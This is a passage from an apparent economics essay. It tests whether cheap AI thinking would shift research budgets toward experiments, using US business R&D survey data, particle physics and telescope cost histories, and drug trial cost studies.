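Rising pay for scarce researchers can also keep cognition expensive. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which building AI requires workers, such as machine-learning engineers, whom other industries also want. As AI improves, these workers' pay grows faster than the economy, while the pay of workers whom AI can replace falls. The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how large the pay rises would be, but even modest ones could hide complementarity. In the earlier example where free AI makes cognition only 19 percent cheaper, a 23 percent pay rise cancels the saving, and the experimental share stays the same at any σ.

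AI sellers can keep part of the savings. In the same model, a monopolist charges more for AI than competing sellers would, which slows its adoption. Suppose the cost of supplying AI thinking falls 100-fold but the price falls only 10-fold. If AI does all of a laboratory's thinking and σ is 0.5, the experimental share rises from 40 to 68 percent, rather than to the 87 percent it would reach if the price also fell 100-fold. Someone who mistook the seller's costs for its prices would estimate σ at 0.75. But the effects of monopoly and of scarce researchers partly offset each other, because a monopolist that restricts output also hires fewer AI builders and so bids up their pay less.

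Experimental budgets may also be fixed for years. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand recall that the NHGRI had to fund large, stable sequencing centres to get the benefits of scale, typically with grants lasting three to five years. A centre that gained access to cheap AI early in such a grant might have to wait for the next one to spend the savings on machines. Organisations also need time to redesign their work around AI, and Bontadini and colleagues argue that during this transition, cost shares respond less to a lower AI price than they eventually will. Conversely, a building approved years ago raises the experimental share during construction, whatever has happened to the price of thinking.

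### Why spending on AI services can rise

Rapid growth in spending on AI services can be consistent with complementarity, because AI is only one part of cognition. Suppose the California laboratory described earlier raises its AI spending from $100,000 to $500,000 a year and cuts its payroll from $900,000 to $400,000. Its total spending on cognition falls from $1.0 million to $0.9 million. With experimental costs unchanged at $1.2 million, the experimental share rises from 55 to 57 percent.

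This laboratory has replaced people with AI, which is evidence about a different elasticity. Bontadini and colleagues compare AI capital's share of income with labour's. If the quality-adjusted price of AI falls and AI's share grows relative to labour's, the two are substitutes. In the previous section's notation, that would be evidence that τ is above one, but σ could still be well below one.

Total spending on thinking can also grow if the research budget grows. In the earlier example, where the price of thinking falls 100-fold and σ = 0.5, spending on thinking per experiment drops to a tenth of its previous level. If funders respond to the lower cost of research by paying for 20 times as many experiments, total spending on thinking doubles. Experimental spending rises 20-fold, so the experimental share still goes up.

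AI's share of spending may also rise for some years before it falls, as computers' share of income did. Evidence against complementarity has to come from comparing total spending on cognition, both human and AI, with experimental costs.

### Reading prices and shares together

The first explanation in each cell below assumes that the questions, the rules and the mix of fields stay the same, and that budgets have had time to adjust. The relative price is the price of experiments compared with the effective price of all cognition, which includes researchers' pay and AI sellers' margins.

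| | Experimental share rises | Experimental share stays flat | Experimental share falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinking gets relatively cheaper** | σ is below one. Harder questions or new rules could also explain it. | σ is close to one, or it is below one and budgets are fixed or experiments rationed. | σ is above one, or money has moved to fields that need few experiments. |
| **Relative price stays the same** | No evidence about σ. Likely causes are harder questions, regulation or a shift between fields. | No evidence about σ, since any value predicts this. | No evidence about σ. Likely causes are questions that need more analysis or a shift between fields. |
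| **Experiments get relatively cheaper** | σ is above one, or cheap experiments have opened up questions that need many more of them. | σ is close to one, or it is below one and bigger questions have offset the lower price. | σ is below one, or money has moved to fields that need few experiments. |

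## What do official statistics show about the make-up of research spending?

American companies report their research costs to the government in categories such as pay, materials and depreciation, rather than as thinking and experiments. To estimate the experimental share, we have to decide where each category belongs. The main source is an annual survey that the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, runs with the Census Bureau. It covers companies with ten or more employees. For 2023, it sampled 46,000 of them and had a response rate of 71 percent.

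The percentages below are calculated from dollar amounts in NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* for 2022 and its *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* for 2023. They cover research that companies carried out themselves in the United States, whoever paid for it. Spending on this research totaled $692 billion in 2022 and $722 billion in 2023.

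| Cost | 2022 | 2023 | Where it mostly belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | 53.5 percent | 53.7 percent | Thinking, except technicians' work |
| Stock-based pay | 10.4 | 11.7 | Thinking |
| Temporary staff | 4.5 | 4.2 | Thinking, except technicians' work |
| Materials and supplies | 6.6 | 6.3 | Experiments |
| Depreciation | 3.3 | 3.7 | Experiments |
| Leases and rent | 1.6 | 1.7 | Experiments |
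| Equipment written off at once | 1.6 | 1.6 | Experiments |
| Purchased services other than research | 3.3 | 3.5 | Unclear |
| Royalties and licence fees | 0.6 | 0.6 | Unclear |
| Other | 14.7 | 12.9 | Unclear |

Labour in the broad sense (the first three rows) made up 68.3 percent of costs in 2022 and 69.7 percent in 2023. The four physical inputs made up 13.0 percent in 2022 and 13.3 percent in 2023, but they include some non-experimental spending, such as the rent on a programmer's office.

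When a company buys a microscope that will last for years, it usually records the purchase as capital spending and charges part of the price to research each year as depreciation. Adding capital spending to the costs above, which already include depreciation, would therefore count the microscope twice. To measure what companies paid for long-lived equipment in a particular year, we should replace depreciation with capital spending. In 2023, companies' capital spending on research was $38.0 billion and depreciation was $26.6 billion, so replacing one with the other raises the physical share from 13.3 to 14.6 percent.

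Capital spending exceeds depreciation in any growing budget, so the gap between them does not show that research is becoming more equipment-heavy. If capital spending grows 8 percent a year and equipment lasts seven years, spending will exceed depreciation by about 30 percent even if the mix of inputs stays the same. The actual excess in 2023 was 43 percent.

### Costs that end up in the wrong place

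The labour figure includes technicians' bench work, as it does in the California laboratory's accounts. NCSES estimates that companies employed 1.44 million researchers, 502,000 technicians and 187,000 support staff on research in the United States in 2023. If a technician costs half as much as the average of the other two groups, technicians account for about 13 percent of labour costs and 9 percent of all research costs. Counting that money as experimental spending raises the experimental share from 13 to 23 percent.

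This problem could get worse as AI spreads. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, suggests that if AI makes thinking abundant, human workers might first move to running more experiments, and robots might take over that work later. During the first stage, companies would report the same salaries as before, so labour's share of costs could stay near 70 percent while the share spent on experiments rose steeply.

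A company that hires another firm to run a study records a single payment rather than labour costs, even if most of the money goes to the other firm's scientists. The table above avoids this problem by leaving out the $55 billion that companies paid others for domestic research in 2023. When another American company in the survey does the work, the costs appear in that company's accounts. Labour made up 61 percent of the costs of research that companies did with other people's money, compared with 71 percent for research they funded themselves.

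Computing is the hardest cost to classify. The survey has no separate category for cloud computing or AI services, so a company could reasonably enter them under leases, purchased services or other costs. Those three categories came to $131 billion in 2023, or 18 percent of the total. They may also combine computing for experiments with AI inference used for research, so if the labour share falls because AI services have replaced analysts, the fall is not evidence of a shift towards experiments.

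How we treat these costs makes a large difference to the experimental share of American business research in 2023:

| What counts as experimental | Experimental share |
|---|---|
| The four physical inputs | 13 percent |
| The same, with capital spending in place of depreciation | 15 percent |
| The four physical inputs and technicians' pay | 23 percent |
| All of these (with depreciation) and every unclear cost | 40 percent |

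The earlier calculations started from a share of 40 percent, the top of this range. With σ = 0.5 and experiments fixed, that share limits what free thinking could achieve to 2.5 times the starting amount of research. Starting from 13 percent would raise the limit to about 7.5 times.

### A worked reading: companies with one to nine employees

Very small companies answer a different survey with fewer categories. According to NCSES's *Annual Business Survey aggregate R&D estimates, by questionnaire reference and company size*, companies with one to nine employees in selected industries had domestic research costs of $7.1 billion in 2023.

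| Cost | Amount | Share of all domestic costs | Share of in-house costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | $4.01 billion | 56 percent | 67 percent |
| Payments to others for research | $1.17 billion | 17 percent | (excluded) |
| Materials and supplies | $0.55 billion | 8 percent | 9 percent |
| Equipment written off at once | $0.17 billion | 2 percent | 3 percent |
| Depreciation | $0.05 billion | 1 percent | 1 percent |
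| Other | $1.17 billion | 16 percent | 20 percent |

Pay accounts for 56 percent of the spending, but not all of the other 44 percent is experimental spending. Its largest item is payments to others, and much of that money pays for people too. If the contractors spent 61 percent on labour, as larger companies did on research that others paid for, total labour costs would be about 66 percent of the $7.1 billion. Without the payments to others, pay is 67 percent of the remaining $5.9 billion.

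The physical inputs make up 13 percent of this in-house spending, the same as in larger companies. Other costs make up 20 percent, so the experimental share is between 13 and 33 percent before any adjustment for technicians. Depreciation is a particularly poor measure of these companies' equipment spending. They charged $49 million of depreciation to research but spent $149 million on new research machinery in the same year.

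### Checking the 70 percent labour share

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a 70 percent labour share as the elasticity of research effort with respect to thinking. This is close to the 69.7 percent in the 2023 survey, but the survey figure includes stock-based pay and temporary staff. Salaries, wages and benefits alone were 54 percent.

The broader figure is the better measure of labour because shares given to a software company's engineers as part of their pay are also payment for work. Temporary staff belong in it for the same reason. NCSES defines temporary staff as people who do similar work to the company's own employees but have another employer, such as a staffing agency, or work on site as independent consultants.

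The figure is less suitable as a measure of thinking. Excluding technicians, assuming they cost half as much as other staff, lowers it to about 60 percent. It would rise again if some of the unclear costs turned out to be for AI services or consultants' advice.

The difference matters when we extrapolate. In a Cobb–Douglas function with all other inputs fixed, a 100-fold increase in thinking multiplies research effort by 25 if the elasticity is 0.70, by 16 if it is 0.60 and by 12 if it is 0.54. If the inputs are complements, each of these increases is smaller.

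The survey also covers only businesses. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* gives a national total that includes universities, government laboratories and non-profit organisations. Businesses of all sizes carried out about 78 percent of the total. A labour share of 70 percent describes American business research reasonably well, but the other 22 percent of national R&D could have a different mix of costs.

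### Software and pharmaceuticals

The mix of costs differs far more between industries than it changed between 2022 and 2023. The table shows in-house costs for companies with ten or more employees in 2022, calculated from NCSES data. Labour includes stock-based pay and temporary staff.

| Industry | Labour | Physical inputs | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing and hosting | 84 percent | 4 percent | 11 percent |
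| Software publishers | 80 | 5 | 14 |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 64 | 16 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles and parts | 63 | 15 | 21 |
| Aerospace | 61 | 11 | 28 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 54 | 16 | 30 |
| Biotechnology research services | 49 | 15 | 36 |
| Primary metals | 38 | 54 | 8 |

Pharmaceutical companies spent 29 cents on physical inputs for every dollar of labour, compared with 7 cents at software publishers. Before any adjustment for technicians, the experimental share is between 16 and 46 percent in pharmaceuticals and between 5 and 20 percent in software. The ranges overlap mainly because pharmaceutical companies reported $24.6 billion as "other", more than they spent on all four physical inputs together. This category may well include some of the cost of clinical trials.

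Many trials don't appear in the pharmaceutical row because drug companies hire contractors to run them. Companies in the 2023 survey reported about $31 billion of clinical trial services for others worldwide, although NCSES marks this as an estimate that relies heavily on adjustments for missing responses. Moving trials to a contractor would make a drug company appear less experimental and the contractor's industry appear more so.

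Primary metals is the only industry in the table where physical inputs take more than half the research budget. Materials alone account for 51 percent, presumably because testing a new way of making steel or aluminium uses a lot of metal. But the industry spent only $1.1 billion on research, too little to affect the national figure.

Company size makes much less difference. Physical inputs made up 12 percent of costs both at companies with 10 to 19 employees and at those with 25,000 or more, and 11 to 16 percent in every size group in between.

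The smallest companies show a similar contrast between industries. In 2023, pay made up 84 percent of domestic research costs at software publishers with one to nine employees and 40 percent at pharmaceutical companies of that size, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D costs, by selected industry and type of cost*. The share was 33 percent at small biotechnology research firms, but 40 percent of those firms' costs went to outside parties, and pay was 55 percent of what they spent in-house.

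These differences are large enough that moving 10 percent of all business research spending from pharmaceuticals to software publishing would raise labour's share of the national total by 2.6 percentage points. That is nearly twice the rise the survey recorded between 2022 and 2023.

### What the long record can show

The survey and its predecessors go back to 1953, but their methods have changed several times. NCSES describes the main breaks:

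| Year | Change | Likely effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | NCSES redesigned the survey. | There is no conclusive evidence of a break in spending, but the reported number of full-time-equivalent scientists and engineers unexpectedly fell. |
| 2017 | The minimum company size rose from five to ten employees. | The survey no longer covers the smallest companies. |
| 2018 | NCSES dropped companies with less than $50,000 of research. | Very small: these companies would have added about $70 million in 2023. |
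| 2023 | Some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition of research. | Totals are lower than under the old practice, and NCSES has not revised earlier years. |

Sampling error is a smaller concern than differences in how companies interpret the questions and keep their accounts. The standard error for total business research in 2023 was only 0.27 percent of the estimate. NCSES has no numerical measure of the error caused by those differences, but it singles out large defence contractors and the research services industry, which includes the biotechnology firms in the table above.

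The longest unbroken series divides research by purpose rather than by type of cost. Shares calculated from the national totals that NCSES publishes show that experimental development (turning knowledge into new products and processes) accounted for 66 percent of American research spending in 1953, 58 percent in 2004 and 67 percent in 2023. Basic research rose from 9 percent in 1953 to 19 percent in 2003, then fell back to 15 percent in 2023. Neither series is much of a guide to the experimental share, since basic research includes both pure mathematics and particle physics. But the mix of research has changed considerably over the decades, which could itself have moved the experimental share.

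The research capital series that Growiec, McAdam and Mućk used can grow without any shift towards experiments, because it adds up R&D investment, which in national accounts includes researchers' pay as well as instruments. Suppose a country always spends 13 percent of its research budget on physical inputs, the budget grows 5 percent a year after inflation, and researchers' real pay grows 2 percent a year. Measured research capital eventually also grows 5 percent a year, while the number of researchers grows only about 3 percent. Capital per researcher therefore keeps rising even though the experimental share stays the same. The series is useful for studying how accumulated research effort contributes to new ideas, but a rising trend in it would not be evidence that research was shifting towards experiments before AI.

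### Did anything change after 2022?

Companies spent 19 cents on physical research inputs for every dollar of research labour in both 2022 and 2023, so the two grew at the same rate. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, which makes that year a reasonable baseline. If cheaper thinking from AI had already pushed business research towards experiments, spending on physical inputs should have grown faster than spending on labour in 2023.

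Among the physical inputs, depreciation rose from 3.3 to 3.7 percent of costs and materials fell from 6.6 to 6.3 percent. Labour's share rose by 1.3 percentage points, all because of stock-based pay, whose value depends partly on share prices. The share spent on salaries rose by 0.2 points, and the share spent on temporary staff fell by about the same amount. Pay's share of costs also changed little at the smallest companies. *US Microbusinesses Reported $6 Billion in R&D Costs in 2022* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, puts it at 55 percent of domestic research costs in 2022, compared with 56 percent in 2023.

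The biggest fall was in "other" costs, which dropped by $8.7 billion while total spending rose by $30 billion. The timing suggests that some of the spending companies removed from their 2023 reports had been in this category. If so, part of the rise in labour's share is an artefact of the new reporting practice. The ratio of physical inputs to labour would be less affected, so it is the better measure for comparing the two years.

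A flat ratio in 2023 is only weak evidence against complementarity. Physical inputs were 16 percent of physical and labour costs combined. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, the effective price of cognition would have to fall by a quarter to raise this share to 18 percent. If σ is 0.9, it would have to fall by more than three quarters. These are average falls across all business research, including the work of people whom AI had not yet helped. AI is unlikely to have made thinking that much cheaper by 2023, so the ratio could have stayed almost flat even if thinking and experiment are strong complements.

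Spending on AI research grew quickly. Companies with ten or more employees funded $29 billion of domestic AI research in 2021, according to NCSES, and the 2023 survey shows $62 billion of AI research that companies both funded and carried out. More than half of the 2023 estimate comes from adjustments for missing responses. Neither figure separates computing costs from staff costs, so the accounts of individual AI companies are more useful for comparing the two.

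SSTI's *Useful Stats*, a series from an American non-profit that follows regional technology policy, gives a business research total of $765 billion for 2024, an increase of 6.9 percent. That implies a 2023 total of about $716 billion rather than the $722 billion that NCSES first published, so the agency may have revised its figure. Companies in the 2023 survey had expected to carry out about $815 billion of domestic research in 2024. They evidently overestimated by about $50 billion, which is a reason not to rely on such projections for signs of a shift. The total alone does not show whether the mix of costs changed.

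Another break in the data will affect comparisons with later years. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD)*, the survey ended after the 2024 survey year and the Annual Business Survey now collects the data. The Annual Business Survey's tables for very small companies have no separate categories for stock-based pay or temporary staff. If its tables for larger companies also dropped these categories and counted both under "other", labour's share would appear to fall from 70 to 54 percent even if companies did research exactly as before.

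## Has big science become more instrument-heavy as it grew more expensive?

Particle physics and astronomy have far longer budget records than the business survey's two comparable years, and their instruments have become famously expensive. But projects can cost more without instruments taking a larger share of a field's money. Suppose a field spends $300 million a year, a third of it on building instruments. If it builds one $1 billion instrument in ten years instead of ten at $100 million each, the cost per project rises tenfold, but instruments still take a third of the budget.

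Expensive instruments also occupy many people. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, compares the materials cost of ATLAS, one of the two largest detectors at its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), with the annual budget of a big Formula 1 team, about 535 million Swiss francs. Some 3,000 scientists work on ATLAS. If each worked only on ATLAS and was paid 100,000 francs a year, their total pay would exceed the materials cost in less than two years.

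### Accelerators

Physicists measure the reach of an accelerator by the energy of its collisions, in gigaelectronvolts (GeV). Zimmermann (2018), in *Future Colliders for Particle Physics*, puts the construction cost per GeV at about 60 million francs for CERN's Proton Synchrotron of 1959 and 0.3 million for the LHC, which started in 2008. Both figures are in 2008 francs, so the cost per GeV fell 200-fold. The Proton Synchrotron reached about 7.4 GeV when its protons hit a stationary target, which implies a total cost of about 440 million francs. CERN puts the LHC's cost at 4.6 billion. The total cost therefore rose about tenfold, while the collision energy rose nearly 2,000-fold.

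Much of the saving came from the idea of colliding two beams head-on. When a moving proton hits a stationary one, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, whereas two protons meeting head-on can use all of theirs. One LHC beam aimed at a stationary target would make only about 115 GeV available, instead of 14,000. At the LHC's price, that is roughly 37 million francs per GeV, not far below the 1959 figure, though a single-beam machine would be somewhat cheaper to build. Good thinking can therefore replace a lot of hardware, even in particle physics.

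*A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators* (Shiltsev, 2014) converts the costs of 17 recent machines and proposals to 2014 dollars and a common accounting method. Shiltsev found that the cost of the main components grows roughly with the square root of the energy, so quadrupling the energy about doubles that cost. The last row below is a projection from his model. One teraelectronvolt (TeV) is 1,000 GeV.

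| Proton collider | Energy | Cost in 2014 dollars | Cost per TeV |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHIC, New York (1999) | 0.5 TeV | $0.8–1.2 billion | $1.6–2.4 billion |
| LHC (2008) | 14 TeV | $7–11 billion | $0.5–0.8 billion |
| Superconducting Super Collider, Texas (Congress cancelled it in 1993) | 40 TeV | $19–25 billion | $0.5–0.6 billion |
| Proposed 100 TeV collider at CERN | 100 TeV | $21–39 billion | $0.2–0.4 billion |

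The first two machines reused existing tunnels and other equipment, so their figures are on the low side. Differences in accounting affect the figures even more. European laboratories usually quote the contracts for the main items, while American ones add research, design, management, overheads and contingency. Shiltsev says these additions make the quoted cost of the same machine 2 to 2.5 times as high.

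CERN now wants to build the Future Circular Collider first as a machine that smashes electrons into positrons, in a ring 91 kilometres around. A proton collider might later reuse the tunnel. The CERN Council chose the electron-positron machine as its preferred next project in May 2026, and CERN Courier's *Strategy, updated* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date for deciding whether to build it. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) reports that the laboratory must first find 15.3 billion francs, or about $19 billion. Private donors have pledged 860 million euros, about 5 percent of that (CERN, 2025). In late October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) still described the funding talks ahead as difficult.

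This collider would cost more than 100 times as much per GeV as the LHC. Electrons on a circular path radiate energy, and the loss per turn grows with the fourth power of their energy, so even a huge ring reaches only a few hundred GeV. Physicists want the collider for precise measurements, which depend on the number of collisions. The design that Zimmermann describes would produce collisions at more than 100 times the rate of CERN's last electron collider. Whether a unit of capability has become cheaper therefore depends on which capability physicists need for their next question.

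### Telescopes

van Belle, Meinel and Meinel (2021), in *The Scaling Relationship Between Telescope Cost and Aperture Size*, give construction costs for a century of telescopes in 2000 dollars. Grosson, Lokhorst and McConnachie (2026), in *Exploring the trade-space of distributed aperture telescopes for faint-object spectroscopy*, cover recent and planned ones in 2025 dollars. The Keck telescope in Hawaii appears in both, so the last column uses its cost per square metre of aperture as the unit.

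| Telescope (date of cost figure) | Diameter | Cost | Cost per square metre (Keck = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In 2000 dollars* | | | |
| Yerkes (1897) | 1.0 m | $10 million | 7.2 |
| Hooker (1917) | 2.5 m | $9 million | 1.1 |
| Hale (1928) | 5.1 m | $60 million | 1.7 |
| Mayall (1970) | 4.0 m | $42 million | 1.9 |
| Keck (1985) | 10 m | $139 million | 1 |
| *In 2025 dollars* | | | |
| Keck | 10 m | $283 million | 1 |
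| Giant Magellan (planned) | 25.4 m | $2,607 million | 1.4 |
| Thirty Meter (planned) | 30 m | $2,985 million | 1.2 |
| Extremely Large (due 2029) | 39.5 m | $1,648 million | 0.4 |

The total costs rise steeply, but the cost per square metre shows no clear trend after Yerkes, which used a lens instead of a mirror. Before 1980, costs grew with the 2.8th power of the diameter, so a telescope twice as wide cost 7 times as much for 4 times the area. At that rate, scaling up the Hale telescope to Keck's size would have cost almost $400 million in 2000 dollars. Keck cost about a third of that because its designers built the mirror from segments. Like other telescopes of its generation, it also had a compact mount that was practical only with computer control. Grosson and colleagues find that the cost of segmented telescopes now grows only in proportion to area.

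They also propose replacing big telescopes with many small ones for work that doesn't need sharp images. In their simulations, 500 half-metre telescopes costing $60 million match a five-hour observation of a faint galaxy by one of the Very Large Telescope's four main units, which cost about $500 million.

The cost of space telescopes has grown faster. The 2016 paper *What can Space Resources do for Astronomy and Planetary Science?* finds that the cost of leading X-ray missions rose about 20-fold, after adjusting for inflation, between Uhuru in 1970 and Chandra in 1999.

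### Price, Weinberg and Rescher

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, offered an early explanation for such growth in a 1961 *Science* article that popularised the term "big science". He worried that scientists had begun spending money instead of thinking. Money had become plentiful while thought remained scarce, so they were tempted to order a new reactor rather than devise a clever experiment for an existing one. Weinberg was describing money and thought as substitutes. If he was right, abundant thinking should let scientists get by with fewer reactors.

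In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price used statistics to argue that the cost of science rises with the square of the number of scientists. Doubling the number of scientists would therefore quadruple the total cost and double the cost per scientist. Unless pay per scientist rises as fast, pay's share of spending must fall. If pay starts at 60 percent of the budget and stays the same per person, one doubling of the workforce cuts its share to 30 percent. Price didn't expect science to keep growing exponentially, and pay's share can't have kept falling like this for long, because pay still makes up most of the cost of American business research.

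In *Scientific Progress* (1978), Nicholas Rescher explained rising costs by comparing research to exploring a territory whose dimensions are physical quantities such as energy, pressure and temperature. Scientists first discover what their existing equipment can reach. After that, the next major findings lie at higher energies or lower temperatures, which require more powerful and expensive technology. A steady flow of major discoveries therefore requires exponentially growing effort.

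Rescher's argument fits the accelerator and telescope totals well. But it implies a rising experimental share only if the thinking behind each discovery grows more slowly than the equipment, which is not obvious. A 2015 joint paper by ATLAS and its sister experiment CMS on the Higgs boson's mass listed more than 5,000 authors.

### Three decades of American particle physics budgets

The US Department of Energy pays for about 85 percent of American particle physics, and its budget for the field separates research from the operation and construction of facilities. The table gives each part's share of that budget, calculated from AIP's *Department of Energy FY95 Budget Request* (1994), from the amounts in *Detector R&D* (2016) divided by that year's total of $766 million, and from Department of Energy (2026) figures. Research in 1994 includes accelerator and detector technology, which was then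 a separate budget line but which the department now counts as research.

| Fiscal year | Total | Research | Operations | Projects, equipment and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $617 million | 33 percent | 43 percent | 24 percent |
| 2015 | $766 million | 44 percent | 35 percent | 22 percent |
| 2026 | $1,235 million | 35 percent | 32 percent | 33 percent |

If we treat the research line as thinking and everything else as experimental, the experimental share was 67 percent in 1994, about half in 2010, and 65 percent in 2026. The 2010 share is an estimate based on Crawford (2016), *Evolution of the DOE HEP Research Program*, which reports that research funding fell by about 20 percent between 2010 and the request for 2017. That implies research funding of about $410 million in 2010, or roughly half the budget.

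Each of these budget lines covers both thinking and experiment. The project line covers engineers as well as suppliers, and the research line includes prototypes of magnets and detectors. According to the *Report of the Snowmass 2021 Collider Implementation Task Force* (2022), part of a planning exercise by American particle physicists, building a collider takes about 1.8 staff-years per million dollars of construction cost, and labour adds about 36 percent to that cost, which makes it about a quarter of the total. If a quarter of all project and equipment money is counted as thinking, the experimental share is 61 percent in 1994 and 57 percent in 2026, so it still did not rise.

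The swings have well-documented causes. In 1994, the department was running several accelerators and building two more. Over the following years it finished those projects and began closing its colliders, as American physicists moved their work to the LHC. HEPAP's *University Grants Program Subpanel Report* (2007), from the panel that advises the government on particle physics, predicted that the closures would free money for other uses. An accounting change also raised the research share, because by 2008 the department had moved the cost of running a large accelerator in California to another programme. The larger share did not mean more university scientists, however, and the panel's chair, Shochet (2007), wrote of a decade-long decline in research personnel.

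The later fall was deliberate. By 2014, spending on new facilities had reached a low, and a planning panel recommended raising construction's share of the budget to 20 to 25 percent. Gaitskell and Lippincott quote this target in *Research Funding in Cosmic Frontier (CF) and throughout HEP*. HEPAP (2016) confirmed that the department had cut research to make room for projects. Technology development took the largest cut, about 50 percent between 2010 and 2017 by Crawford's account, and some of that money had been paying for hardware. Research still received more than 40 percent of the budget in 2018.

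Projects have since gone well past the target, largely because of one experiment, DUNE, which will send neutrinos from Fermilab, near Chicago, to detectors deep underground in South Dakota. Its estimated cost had risen 40 percent to $2.6 billion by 2020, AIP reported, and is now $3.3 billion. Rameika (2026), who heads the department's particle physics office, says in the presentation *HEP to DPF* that even this is too little for the planned scope. DUNE and its facilities take a fifth of the 2026 budget.

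Rameika's figures also show that the department pays for projects first, then operations, and research gets what is left. In 2026 the total available fell by 2 percent, operations rose by 5 percent, and research fell by 8 percent. The administration's 2027 request would continue this trend by raising the two big construction projects from 30 to 37 percent of the total, although the House proposed a larger overall budget that would leave more for everything else.

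The split also depends on whose accounts we look at. Fermilab builds and runs the machines that university physicists use, and research makes up only 15 percent of the department's 2026 spending there. American accounts also leave out most of the cost of the LHC, because Europe paid for it. Part of the high research share around 2010 therefore reflects American physicists starting to use the LHC, and the experimental share of the field worldwide may have moved differently.

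### Did cheaper computing play a part?

Computing became far cheaper between the 1960s and the 2010s, and it took over a good deal of the thinking in particle physics. Laboratories once employed teams of people to examine photographs of particle tracks by eye. Software now does this work for the LHC's detectors, faster than any human team could. If thinking and experiment are complements, the falling cost of computing should have shifted budgets towards instruments.

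The expected effect is small, however, if people still do most of the thinking. If computing made up a tenth of the cost of thinking in 1994 and has since become free, thinking as a whole is 19 percent cheaper, on the same assumptions as in the earlier example with free AI. At σ = 0.5, that raises the experimental share from 67 to 69 percent, a change too small to detect in a budget that swung by more than 15 points for other reasons. If computers had instead cut thinking as a whole to a quarter of its cost, the share should have reached 80 percent. The actual share of 65 percent in 2026 would then be evidence against strong complementarity, unless instruments had also become cheaper. They did become somewhat cheaper, partly because of the same computers, as the new telescope mounts show.

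The timing doesn't support complementarity either. Telescopes were already becoming much more expensive before electronic computers existed, with a sixfold rise from Yerkes to Hale. The experimental share of the American particle physics budget was lowest around 2010, after decades of falling computing prices, and it recovered when a panel asked for more construction and DUNE overran its budget. Harder research questions explain the rising cost of single machines better than cheaper computing does. The experimental share has mostly followed decisions about which machines to open, close or leave to other countries, and it would probably have done so whatever the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiment.

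## How much of the rising cost of new drugs comes from clinical trials?

Clinical trials account for about three quarters of the increase in the cost of a new drug between the 1980s and the early 2010s. Their share of the cost jumped from 42 percent for drugs approved in the 1980s to 70 percent for drugs approved in the 1990s, then stayed flat while the total cost rose another 2.7-fold. Drug companies have to pay for a new set of large experiments with every product, unlike particle physicists, who can use one collider for decades.

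### From target to approval

A drug project usually begins with a target, such as a protein involved in a disease, and a search for a compound that acts on it.

| Step | What happens | Main input |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Biologists work out what a drug should act on. | Thinking and laboratory work |
| Discovery | Chemists make compounds and screen them for activity. | Laboratory work |
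| Preclinical testing | Researchers check for toxicity in cells and animals. | Laboratory work |
| Phase I | A small number of usually healthy volunteers take the drug to establish safe doses. | Human trial |
| Phase II | Patients, sometimes hundreds, provide the first real evidence that it works. | Human trial |
| Phase III | Large trials, with up to thousands of patients, confirm the benefit and reveal rarer side effects. | Human trial |
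| Review | The company compiles its evidence and the regulator assesses it. | Thinking |

Designing trials and analysing their data takes thinking, so the clinical share of a drug's cost is not the same as the experimental share. A large shift in one should still affect the other.

### Three studies by DiMasi and colleagues

The best long record comes from Joseph DiMasi of Tufts University and his co-authors, who surveyed drug companies about randomly chosen drugs in three studies: DiMasi, Hansen and colleagues (1991), in *Cost of innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*; DiMasi, Hansen and Grabowski (2003), in *The price of innovation*; and DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*. All three cover drugs that the companies developed themselves, and they use similar methods. The 2016 calculation, in 2013 dollars, goes as follows:

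1. Phase I costs $25.3 million on average. Phase II costs $58.6 million, but only 59.5 percent of drugs get that far, and Phase III costs $255.4 million, but only 21.1 percent do. The expected cost of trials per drug that enters them is therefore $114.2 million.
2. Only 11.83 percent of these drugs win approval. Dividing by that figure adds the cost of failures and gives $965 million per approved drug.
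3. Companies can't assign much of their early research to particular drugs. The study therefore compares their total preclinical spending with their clinical spending five years later. Preclinical work makes up 30.8 percent of the combined total, or $430 million per approved drug.
4. These two amounts add up to $1,395 million, which is the out-of-pocket cost. Investors also wait years for any return. Charging 10.5 percent a year for their money, the cost of capital, raises the total to $2,558 million.

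The table shows costs from all three studies in 2013 dollars, using the later studies' inflation adjustments. Costs are out of pocket, per approved drug, and include spending on drugs that failed.

| | 1991 study | 2003 study | 2016 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and companies | 93 from 12 | 68 from 10 | 106 from 10 |
| First tested in humans | 1970–1982 | 1983–1994 | 1995–2007 |
| Chance of approval on entering trials | 23 percent | 21.5 percent | 11.8 percent |
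| Preclinical cost | $117 million | $157 million | $430 million |
| Clinical cost | $86 million | $367 million | $965 million |
| Total | $203 million | $524 million | $1,395 million |
| Clinical share | 42 percent | 70 percent | 69 percent |
| Clinical share including cost of capital | 33 percent | 58 percent | 57 percent |

The out-of-pocket share is the better measure here because it leaves out the cost of capital. That cost is not a payment for thinking or experiments, and it gives more weight to preclinical work only because that work comes first. Both measures show the same jump and then the same plateau. An even earlier study, by Ronald Hansen in 1979, implies a clinical share of about 46 percent for drugs approved in the 1970s, so the share fell slightly before it jumped.

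These studies are poor evidence for a steady shift towards experiments. Clinical costs made up almost 90 percent of the increase from the first study to the second, but 69 percent from the second to the third. That was about their existing share of the total cost, so the share stayed about the same.

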